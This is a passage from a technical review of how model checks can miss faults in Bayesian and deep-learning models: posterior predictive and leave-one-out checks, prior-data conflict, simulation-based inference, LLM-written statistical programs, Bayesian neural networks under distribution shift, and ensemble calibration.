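A check on the mean passes whatever the data are, because the analyst has used the same mean to fit the model and to test it. The posterior is centred on the observed mean, so half of the replicated means are above it and half below, and the tail probability is 0.5.

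This double use of the data affects most posterior predictive checks to some degree. Tesso and Vehtari explain that the tail probabilities tend to cluster around 0.5 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1, even when the model is true. A tail probability of 0.2 can therefore be more surprising than it looks. The choice of statistic also matters. If the model had estimated the standard deviation from the data, it would have matched the spread too, and a fault in the shape of the distribution would show up only in a statistic the fit had not matched, such as the largest value.

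One remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and compare its predictions with the rest. Tesso and Vehtari report experiments by Moran and colleagues in which this method detected faults more often than posterior predictive checks with corrected tail probabilities. But fitting the model to less data can make a fault harder to see.

Plots can also hide a misfit. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) explain that the smoothed density curves many packages draw by default can blur a sharp step or a hard boundary in the data. They propose that software test whether a plot represents the data before anyone uses it to judge a model, and they often prefer plots that show a hundred quantiles as separate dots. They also say that no general check, visual or numerical, would reveal everything about a model's predictions.

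### Leaving out one observation at a time

Leave-one-out checking avoids most of the double use and still fits the model to nearly all the data. For each observation $y_i$, the analyst predicts it from a fit to the others, $y_{-i}$, and records where the real value falls in the predicted distribution:

$$p_i=\int_{-\infty}^{y_i}p(\tilde y_i\mid y_{-i})\,d\tilde y_i .$$

If the predictions are calibrated, these values should be spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1. As with the ranks in simulation-based calibration, a pile-up at both ends means the predictions are too narrow. In the measurement example, about 51 of the 100 values would fall below 0.025 or above 0.975, compared with five if the model were calibrated. The analyst usually doesn't have to fit the model 100 times, because software can reweight the draws from a single fit using the Pareto-smoothed importance ratios described earlier.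 These ratios come with a warning when the reweighting is unreliable.

The values are not independent, because any two of the fits share all but two observations. Tesso and Vehtari prove that this dependence matters in finite samples and grows with the complexity of the model. Standard tests of uniformity assume independence, so they reject too rarely and miss some miscalibrated models. Tesso and Vehtari's alternative computes a separate p-value at each point and combines them with a method that allows for dependence. It also colours the parts of the plot that contribute most to a rejection, which helps the analyst identify the kind of fault.

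The values can be evenly spread even when the predictions have large errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts the same distribution of temperatures for every day, the distribution over the whole year. The values for the year would be evenly spread, but nearly all of those for January would be low. A model that always outputs 90% has the same fault. In both cases, the analyst has to split the observations by something other than the prediction and check each group.

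### When the prior and the data disagree

The prior can be wrong even if the rest of the model is right. In *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, Wang, Evans and Nott (2025) treat prior–data conflict as a form of misspecification separate from any fault in the likelihood. They warn against combining conflicting information without thought.

Suppose a parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single measurement with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 10. The posterior has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71. It is concentrated around a value that neither the prior nor the measurement supports, and it would be just as narrow if the measurement had been 0. The analyst can detect the conflict by comparing the measurement with its prior predictive distribution, which has standard deviation 1.41. The measurement is about seven standard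 deviations from the mean of that distribution. The comparison doesn't show whether the prior or the noise model is at fault, since a faulty instrument would give the same result. A bad prior matters less with more data. If 10,000 measurements had a mean of 10, the prior would shift the posterior mean by only a tenth of the posterior standard deviation.

A sensitivity check asks how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. The simplest version refits the model with a few alternatives. Wang and colleagues work with a whole class of priors, consisting of every density whose shape fits between a lower and an upper curve. Bayes' rule multiplies both curves by the same likelihood, so the posteriors also fit between two curves, and the analyst can read off the lowest and highest probability of any event. If the lower curve is the upper one divided by $r$, an event with posterior probability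 $P$ under the reference prior has the range

$$\frac{P}{P+r(1-P)}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{P}{P+(1-P)/r}.$$

Setting $r=2$ lets the relative weight of any two parameter values change by up to a factor of two, which turns a posterior probability of 95% into a range from 90.5% to 97.4%.

A narrow range is reassuring only about the prior, because every posterior in the class uses the same likelihood. In the measurement example, 100 measurements would outweigh almost any reasonable prior, so the faulty interval would barely change from one prior to another.

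### A straight line fitted to a curve

All of these checks judge the model where there are data. A fault that is negligible there can be large elsewhere.

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, and an analyst fits a straight line to 50 points spread evenly between $x=0$ and $x=1$, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The closest line is approximately $y=x-1/6$. Over this range it is never wrong by more than about 0.17, a third of the noise's standard deviation, and the curvature raises the typical residual from 0.500 to only 0.506. A posterior predictive check or a leave-one-out plot would almost certainly look fine. Even a test for curvature, with the usual 5% false alarm rate, would detect it less than one time in five.

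At $x=3$ the line predicts 2.8, while the true value is 9. The model's predictive standard deviation, including the noise, rises from about 0.51 in the middle of the data to 0.79 there, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect far from the data. But the prediction is wrong by 6.2, which is about eight of its own standard deviations. The extra uncertainty accounts for not knowing which line is correct, but not for the possibility that the relation isn't linear.

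Adding a quadratic term with a flat prior on its coefficient raises the predictive standard deviation at $x=3$ to about 5.9, more than seven times what it was, and the true value then lies well within the usual range. Yet the 50 points barely distinguish the two models. A model's reported uncertainty far from its data depends mostly on which hypotheses the analyst allowed, and checks against the existing data provide little evidence about that choice. Refitting with a broader model is the most useful test here, although someone has to think of the right way to broaden it.

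### Networks trained on simulations

Misspecification is a more acute problem for the neural networks, mentioned earlier, that output a posterior directly. Scientists use them when they can simulate a process but can't write down the probability of its results. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate the method with a thrown ball. They draw 1,000 throwing angles from a prior, simulate the distance for each with random wind, and train a network $q_\phi$ to minimise

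$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim p(\theta,x)}\bigl[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\bigr],$$

which rewards it for giving high probability to the angle $\theta$ that produced each distance $x$. Given a real throw of 13 metres, the network returns a posterior with two peaks, since both a low and a high angle can produce that distance. It needs no further simulation for each new throw.

The network is trained only on simulated data, and Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, stress that calibration tests apply only to simulated observations with parameters drawn from the training prior. A network can therefore pass all of these tests and still fail on a real observation unlike anything the simulator produces. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that such networks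 extrapolate poorly to these observations and can return overconfident or biased posteriors. Its example is a coastal flood simulator, calibrated on past storms, that may underrepresent extreme winds.

Markov chain Monte Carlo also gives wrong answers when the model is wrong, but *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) points out that it converges to an interpretable answer, the hypothesis closest to the truth. In the model with a standard normal prior and one measurement with noise of 1, a measurement of 50 gives an exact posterior centred on 25, which is absurd but follows from the stated assumptions. A network trained on simulations from this model would have almost no training examples with a measurement above 6, so its answer for 50 would depend on how it extrapolated.

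Researchers have proposed several detectors, most of which test whether the real observation resembles the simulated ones:

- Deistler and colleagues recommend plotting the simulated data and verifying that the observation falls within their range. This takes little effort, even before training, but misses odd combinations of ordinary values.
- A separate network can learn the probability density of the simulated data. If the observation's density is far below that of all the training examples, the simulator is probably misspecified.
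- For images and other large inputs, the test can use the compressed representation inside the network. It can then miss anything that the compression discards.
- Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several networks under identical conditions and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pair of posteriors. Large disagreement on real data suggests misspecification, but it can also come from too few simulations or from randomness in training.

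*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes a case in which disagreement between networks exposed a real problem. The networks were trained on simulations to infer properties of the universe, such as the density of matter, from the distribution of galaxies. On the real observation, separately trained networks gave widely varying posteriors. A projection of the data into a few dimensions confirmed that the observation lay outside the training simulations, but the projection alone would not have shown whether this affected the inference.

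Posterior predictive checks work here too. The analyst runs the simulator with parameters drawn from the network's posterior and compares the output with the real observation. Dax and colleagues call this one of the few diagnostics that respond to a misspecified simulator, though a failed check may equally mean that the network is inaccurate.

None of these methods can detect an error that leaves the real data looking like ordinary simulator output. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high and the simulator doesn't include this error. The readings lie well within the simulated range, the networks agree, and simulations from the posterior match the readings, but the inferred temperature is two degrees too high. Finding the error takes outside information, such as readings from a second thermometer.

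### Statistical programs written by language models

People increasingly ask language models to write Bayesian models as programs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, tested how well the standard checks catch mistakes in such programs. They wrote 20 pairs of programs, each with a correct program and a deliberately faulty one that still ran, and generated ten random data sets for each pair. The 200 cases covered 14 types of fault, including a normal distribution for data with extreme outliers, a missing explanatory variable, and independent errors for data that were correlated over time.

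Their detector rejected a program if any of four diagnostics failed:

- R-hat was 1.05 or more.
- The sampler produced more than 15 divergent transitions.
- A posterior predictive tail probability fell below 0.01 for the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum or the number of zeros.
- The average log-probability of held-out data was more than 0.15 below that of the correct program.

The detector caught 88% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 2% of the correct ones. Ordinary unit tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, caught none of the faulty programs.

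The 88% figure required comparing against the correct program, which a real user would not have. Without any reference, the detector caught 62%. It caught 68% when Xu and colleagues compared the held-out predictions with those of a simple classical regression, and 78% when they used the best of a small library of standard models instead. The last two figures are probably the fairest guide to how the detector would perform in practice, at least for textbook problems like these.

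Used alone, held-out prediction detected 59% of the faults, posterior predictive checks 56%, sampler diagnostics 6%, and simulation-based calibration 5%. Simulation-based calibration did no better than its false alarm rate, as expected, because it draws all its data from the model. Some faults were hard for every check to detect. The full detector found only 26% of the programs that used the wrong link between the explanatory variables and the outcome, since these programs often still reproduced the statistics the checks used.

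Xu and colleagues also had nine language models each write 45 programs from neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task. Between 74% and 100% of each model's programs ran. Of those that ran, the share with a statistical fault ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models have replaced these, and their shares may be lower.

The models then tried to repair their faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. Seven models could make use of it. Across their 98 programs, repairs succeeded in 84% of cases with the diagnostics, 71% with a review by another language model, 63% with a general checklist, and 46% with no feedback, only a request for a corrected version. The rate was lowest, at 36%, when the models were told that all unit tests had passed. This message also did significantly worse than no feedback in a separate experiment with planted faults. Passing an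 irrelevant test can do harm because it discourages a search for the fault. The rule for accepting a repair included the comparison with the correct program, so success rates would probably be lower for a user without one.

The study has two further limits as evidence about silent failure. Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and Bayesian neural networks, because the sampler failed even on the correct programs and the detector could not distinguish bad computation from a bad model. They also drew the held-out data from the same process as the training data. The straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ loses only about 0.01 in average log-probability on new points between 0 and 1, far less than the 0.15 needed for rejection, so it would very probably pass this detector even with the correct program available for comparison.

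## Bayesian neural networks that pass computational checks and fail under shift

Bayesian neural networks, which Xu and colleagues had to leave out, are hard to sample. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) had already tackled that problem by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of what we can learn about a deep network from computational checks.

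The main network was a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Every step of the sampler used the whole training set, because random subsets would have biased the samples. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour. The researchers ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. They intended the method for studying the posterior, not for practical use.

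They then computed R-hat twice, once for the weights and once for the predicted probabilities on test data. About 91% of the probabilities for CIFAR-10 had an R-hat below 1.1, as did 98% of those from a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Most weights also had low R-hats, but some had very large ones, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions of weights.

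Izmailov and colleagues use a version of R-hat that leaves out the square root, so their limit of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the scale defined earlier, which is still looser than the recommended 1.01. They found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but they acknowledge that all the chains could have missed the same region. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) proves that no finite set of diagnostics can rule this out.

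### Why predictions can agree when weights do not

A network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of 256 neurons has about $10^{507}$ equivalent orderings, so separate chains will usually settle in different ones. If a weight averages 1 in one chain and −1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, its R-hat is above 10, even though the two chains may make identical predictions.

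It is less clear how much poor mixing in the weights matters. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also found reasonable diagnostics for the outputs and weaker ones for the weights. It repeats an earlier warning that unconverged weights may not hurt accuracy but do compromise the uncertainty estimates. Yet in its own experiments, adjustments that improved the weights' diagnostics made no appreciable difference to the outputs. Chains can also agree on outputs while sampling slowly. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), one sampler's chains agreed on a network's noise level and test error, with R-hat at most 1.04, but their effective sample size was only 70 to 170.

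R-hat for predictions also covers only the inputs the analyst supplies, which in the 2021 study were ordinary test data. Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain's predictions with those of the other two combined. The predicted classes matched for 94% of ordinary images but only 86% of corrupted ones, and the average distance between the predicted probabilities rose from 0.074 to 0.133. Some of this increase is expected because corrupted images are harder to classify.

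### How silent the failure was

The corrupted images came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur and other damage to the test photographs at five intensities. On average, a single chain's accuracy fell from 89.6% on ordinary images to 70.9% on corrupted ones. An ordinary trained network fell from 83.4% to 71.0%, so the Bayesian six-point lead disappeared. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) highlights a more severe case, in which the Bayesian average scored 44% on the most heavily pixelated images and a single trained network scored 69%, although the objects were still recognisable. On ordinary test data, the Bayesian average had led by more than 5 points.

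A drop in accuracy is a silent failure only if the uncertainty estimate doesn't rise to match. On ordinary images, the Bayesian average was slightly underconfident, while the single network was very overconfident. On corrupted images, the Bayesian average had mixed calibration results and poor log-likelihood, a score that is higher when a model gives more probability to the correct class.

For a smaller network, when Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues averaged over all the corruptions, the Bayesian average had better log-likelihood and calibration than a single network. Under heavy corruption, it did much worse than a deep ensemble, and for the strongest pixelation and impulse noise it did worse than even the single network on both measures. Calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so these scores alone don't prove overconfidence. They do show that the Bayesian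 average's advantage on ordinary images disappeared on some of the images where an overseer would have needed it most.

The Bayesian average was better at flagging unfamiliar subjects. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used its confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.857, and from photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.881. A deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both tasks, and a specialised detector scored 0.882 and 0.991.

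These detection tests used pictures from outside the training classes, so they don't show whether confidence would distinguish a pixelated dog from a clear one, or right answers from wrong ones among pixelated dogs. The failure was partly silent because R-hat, test accuracy and test calibration did not show how corrupted images would affect the network, although the uncertainty estimate still carried information about some kinds of unfamiliar input.

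### A pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced the fault to the posterior itself. Their simplest example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. A neuron in the first layer computes

$$z=\phi\Bigl(\sum_i x_i w_i+b\Bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $b$ is a constant and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. If $x_k$ is zero in every training image, $w_k$ never affects a training prediction, so the likelihood says nothing about it. With a prior that treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule then gives

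$$p(w_k\mid D)=p(w_k).$$

Each posterior sample therefore has a random value for the weight $w_k$, which is harmless while the pixel stays black. Ordinary training optimises a single setting of the weights and penalises large values, so it pushes $w_k$ to zero.

Suppose a camera fault sets 100 of these pixels to 1. Each pixel then adds an independent random weight with prior standard deviation $\alpha$ to the neuron's input. Variances add, so the total has variance $100\alpha^2$ and standard deviation $10\alpha$. The fault therefore shifts the neuron's input by about $10\alpha$ in a typical posterior sample, compared with zero in the ordinary network.

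The effect of the disturbance depends on the rest of the model. Let $\alpha=1$ and suppose the neuron's input is normally 1. In a linear model, the average prediction would stay at 1 and its standard deviation would increase by about 10. This failure is easy to see because the prediction becomes very uncertain. Many networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's output then rises from 1 to about 4.5 on average and is zero in 46% of the posterior samples.

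Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough disturbance to an image determines which class each sampled network in a Bayesian classifier predicts, regardless of the rest of the image. If the networks predict different classes, their average is spread across those classes and correctly indicates high uncertainty, but if most happen to predict the same class, the average is confident for a reason unrelated to what the image shows.

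R-hat can't detect this fault because every chain draws the unused weights from the same prior, so the chains agree. A longer run would only reproduce that prior more accurately. The model also isn't misspecified in the usual sense, since some settings of its weights work much better on the corrupted images. Ordinary training finds one of these settings, but nothing in the training data makes the posterior favor it.

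### Inputs that always move together

The same problem arises for any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels differ by $d$ then adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of about $0.71\,d\alpha$. In general, if every training image satisfies $\sum_j c_j x_j=c_0$, the matching combination of the weights and the constant $b$ keeps its prior distribution.

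Real images mostly satisfy such relations only approximately, but the effect still occurs. On MNIST, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that the first-layer weights almost exactly followed the prior along directions in which the images hardly varied. Adding noise along the 50 directions with the least variation damaged the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network, while noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

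Convolutional networks slide the same small filter over the whole image, so they have no separate weight for a corner pixel, and the relations between pixels that matter are within each small patch. This fits the pattern of failures, since Bayesian networks coped well when a digit was moved sideways, which leaves the patches mostly unchanged, but did very badly when noise broke the relations within patches.

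A small training set can also leave directions untested, even without any shift. With only 50 training digits, a Bayesian network scored 53.4% on ordinary test images and a single trained network scored 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they scored 90.3% and 90.2%. The mechanism doesn't account for every kind of shift. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added pixels that revealed the answer in training images but not in test images, Bayesian networks were more accurate than single networks.

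Approximations that need less computation often avoid this fault because they match the posterior less closely. A deep ensemble averages ordinary trained networks, and training has pushed the untested combinations of weights towards zero in each one. Mean-field variational inference treats all the weights as independent, so it can't leave one combination free while fixing another and tends to narrow both. On digits with Gaussian noise, mean-field variational inference scored 62.5%, against 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for a single network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that when an approximate Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, this may be a sign that it approximates the posterior badly.

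That complicates the use of computational checks on newer samplers. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from the members of a deep ensemble and accepts some bias in exchange for efficiency. If such methods get closer to the exact posterior while keeping the same prior, we should expect their samples to have the posterior's random weights too.

### Repairs to the prior and to the inputs

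The most direct fix is a better prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ is now a scale factor, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Directions in which the training inputs never vary get a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is a ten-thousandth of the usual prior variance, the 100 lit pixels add a disturbance of 0.1 times the usual prior standard deviation instead of ten times.

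EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles in log-likelihood and calibration under corruption, so it improved the uncertainty estimates as well as the predictions. EmpCov did little for digits with added brightness or fog. Those corruptions raise all the pixels together, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. A second prior, which keeps that sum near zero, helped with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise. Lowering the posterior's temperature, which concentrates it on its most probable parameter settings, also helped mainly with noise.

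Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, left the posterior alone and changed the inputs to each layer. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of new images and transforms the network's internal features so that their mean and covariance match those of the training data:

$$H'=\tilde H_{\text{new}}\,C_{\text{new}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}} .$$

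$\tilde H_{\text{new}}$ holds the new features with their mean subtracted, the two $C$ matrices are covariances, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. For a single feature, the transformation rescales the new values to the training spread and centres them on the training mean. A pixel that was always black in training has zero spread and zero mean, so the transformation makes it black in the new data too.

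ShiftMatch does not change training, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the samples from the 512-chip experiment. At the worst level of corruption, it raised the accuracy of these samples by 24.6 points and that of a deep ensemble by 12.4, and the two then performed about equally. A simpler correction that matched only means and variances produced most of these gains (21.9 and 10.6 points). Deep ensembles still had the lowest calibration error.

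Unlike the other methods, ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted images, and it helped less when half the batch was clean. In two tests, it did not make unfamiliar images much harder to detect, although it could have done so by making them resemble the training data. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images barely changed, from 0.851 to 0.848, and the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.874 to 0.920.

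More recent work lets the prior depend on the input. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from nearly the same example, a feature that is constant in training and varies later. In a standard Bayesian model, a new input never changes the posterior over the weights, so they replace the prior $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},x^*)$, which depends on the training inputs and the new input $x^*$, and train a network to approximate the resulting posterior. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) uses the same idea to decide how much to weight each of several models for a given input.

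Slavutsky and Blei report higher accuracy than three other methods on three kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 image. This is only indirect evidence about the 2021 failure, because their networks were small, they did not compare against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or deep ensembles, and 10% of their training images already had the corruption. Their main theoretical guarantee also assumes that shifted inputs stay within the range of the training data. That excludes cases where a pixel that was dark in every training image lights up, although an appendix considers shifts beyond the training range. Other new methods are also unevenly robust. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), which fits an approximate posterior after ordinary training, reports competitive log-likelihood on only some CIFAR-10 corruptions.

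### Simulating predictions on shifted inputs

An analyst could have caught the fault by extending a predictive check to inputs unlike the training data. For the digit classifier, the analyst would brighten the corners of held-out images and run every posterior sample on both the original and altered versions. A seven with bright corners is still a seven, so the existing labels can be used to measure accuracy and calibration. Even without labels, a large change in the predictions would show that the network responds to pixels that should not matter.

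The other checks, in their usual form, would have been less useful. Posterior predictive and leave-one-out checks use the original inputs, in which the corners are black. A sensitivity check on ordinary test images would have been falsely reassuring, because Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that changing the prior's shape, or its scale over a wide range, made little difference on such images. The prior has its full effect only when inputs vary in the untested directions.

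Comparing the posterior's spread with the prior's can reveal those directions. But in the large networks, most individual weights had a posterior spread close to the prior's, so checking each weight separately would have flagged nearly all of them. Comparing the spreads along the directions in which the training images hardly vary is more informative, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did this to confirm their explanation.

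Simulation on shifted inputs still depends on choosing the right shifts. An analyst who tested the EmpCov prior only on noisy digits would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining failure on digits corrupted with fog.

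## How ensembles and other deep-network estimates behave under shift

Exact Bayesian sampling takes too much computation for everyday use, so most engineers use uncertainty estimates that require less. Deep ensembles perform best among these in most tests, but their calibration still worsens under shift.

### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

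$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

With ordinary softmax ($T=1$), scores of 4 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "fox" give "dog" a probability of 0.94. This confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, and nothing in ordinary training makes those gaps shrink on unfamiliar inputs.

Temperature scaling adjusts $T$ after training, using held-out data with known answers. The engineer picks the value that gives those answers the highest likelihood. With $T=2$, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.74, which is correct if the model is right 74% of the time when it produces such scores. If blurred images produce the same scores but the model is right only half the time, the correct temperature is about 5. The engineer can't find that value without correct answers for blurred images.

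Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The engineer runs each input through the network perhaps 30 times, averages the probabilities and treats their variation as epistemic uncertainty. In the theory behind this, which Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) explain in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, each pass draws a set of weights from an approximate posterior.

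The passes may be too similar to expose an error, because they are all variations on one trained network. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* gives the example of a pixel that a network considers 5% likely to belong to a blood vessel. Thirty passes might give values between 3% and 8%, all of which would classify the pixel as background. If half the passes gave 3% and half gave 8%, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty would be about 0.009 bits, even if the pixel was part of a vessel.

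The predictions within a deep ensemble can vary more because each network trains from a different random start. If four of five networks give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.77.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019). They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet), newsgroup posts, and 37 million records of online advertisements. They then made the test data progressively less like the training data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to the photographs, each at five intensities, and replaced a growing share of the entries in the advertising records with random ones.

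Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. The table shows expected calibration error across the shifted versions of three data sets. The upper quartile is the error that the worst quarter of versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median | Advertisements, upper quartile |
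|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data, most clearly for temperature scaling. At the lower quartile of calibration error across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, temperature scaling had an error of 0.022 and the ensemble 0.031. At the upper quartile, temperature scaling had an error of 0.180 and the ensemble 0.110. On the advertisement data, temperature scaling was worse than leaving the model unadjusted.

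Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. But Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated on the advertisements, and mean-field variational inference did best on rotated digits despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones. The digit results would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for ImageNet, where Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working.

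In an additional test, the classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, and the test data also included 60 classes they had never seen. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on predictions with at least 90% confidence.

Müller and colleagues recently found a similar weakness in object detectors. They tested three detectors on images that ranged from scenes in bad weather to cartoons, sketches and tattoos. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and two related methods, one of which randomly skips whole blocks of layers. Accuracy fell sharply as the images became stranger. The entropy of the predictions rose consistently, so the estimates contained some information about the shift, but the rise was far too slight to match the loss of accuracy.

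### Confidence that grows with distance

Softmax confidence can rise as an input moves away from the training data. A network of linear layers and ReLU units is piecewise linear, because each ReLU unit is either on or off. If an input keeps moving in one direction, the units eventually stop switching, and every class score then changes linearly with distance. Unless the two highest scores have the same slope, the gap between them keeps growing and confidence approaches 1.

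For example, if two classes have a score gap of $0.5t$ at distance $t$, confidence is 0.62 at a distance of 1, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at distance 20 to 0.993, but confidence still approaches 1 as the distance grows. Each member of an ensemble is nearly certain at large distances, so the ensemble helps only if its members favour different classes.

This argument applies at extreme distances. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a corrupted photograph may never get that far. The danger is greater for inputs without a natural limit, such as sensor readings in the wrong units.

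### Errors that every member shares

A mistake that all the networks share leaves no disagreement to detect, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow for an ensemble that predicts numbers. Each of the $M$ networks outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $s_m^2$ for the noise around it. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the ensemble's total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} s_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

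Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this split goes wrong when the networks share a bias. This can easily happen, because the networks have the same design, training data and regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting every quirk of its data). If the regularisation smooths away a real feature of the data, every network will miss it in the same way.

The training process then counts the mistake as noise. Each network minimises the average of

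$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log s^2$$

over the training examples. For a given $\mu$, setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero shows that the best variance is the average squared miss:

$$s^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mu)^2\bigr]=(f-\mu)^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $f$ is the true mean and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance. The main text of *Position* prints a version that counts the noise twice, but its appendix has the correct formula.

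Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every network's mean is 0.5 too high. The learned variance is $0.25+0.01=0.26$, so the networks predict noise with a standard deviation of about 0.51. Their means agree, so the epistemic term is close to zero. The total variance is large enough to cover the outcomes, but nearly all of it is in the noise term. An agent designed to ask for help when its epistemic uncertainty is high would not ask, although better information could reduce the variance from 0.26 to 0.01.

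Shift can make the result worse, because the noise term absorbs a bias only where training answers revealed it. On a new kind of input, all the networks might be wrong by 0.5 in the same direction and still predict noise of 0.1. The prediction would then be off by five of its own standard deviations, and neither term would reflect the error. The same problem can affect ensembles of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

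Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to learn the oscillations. On the left, where it was most wrong, it overestimated the noise and gave little epistemic uncertainty. More training data brought the networks' predictions closer together but did not fully remove the error. The researchers saw the same pattern on a real data set.

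Ensembles also leave out part of the ordinary sampling error. All the networks train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training, such as the initial weights, but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure both sources of variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points per data set, the predictions had an average variance of 0.041, while a standard deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

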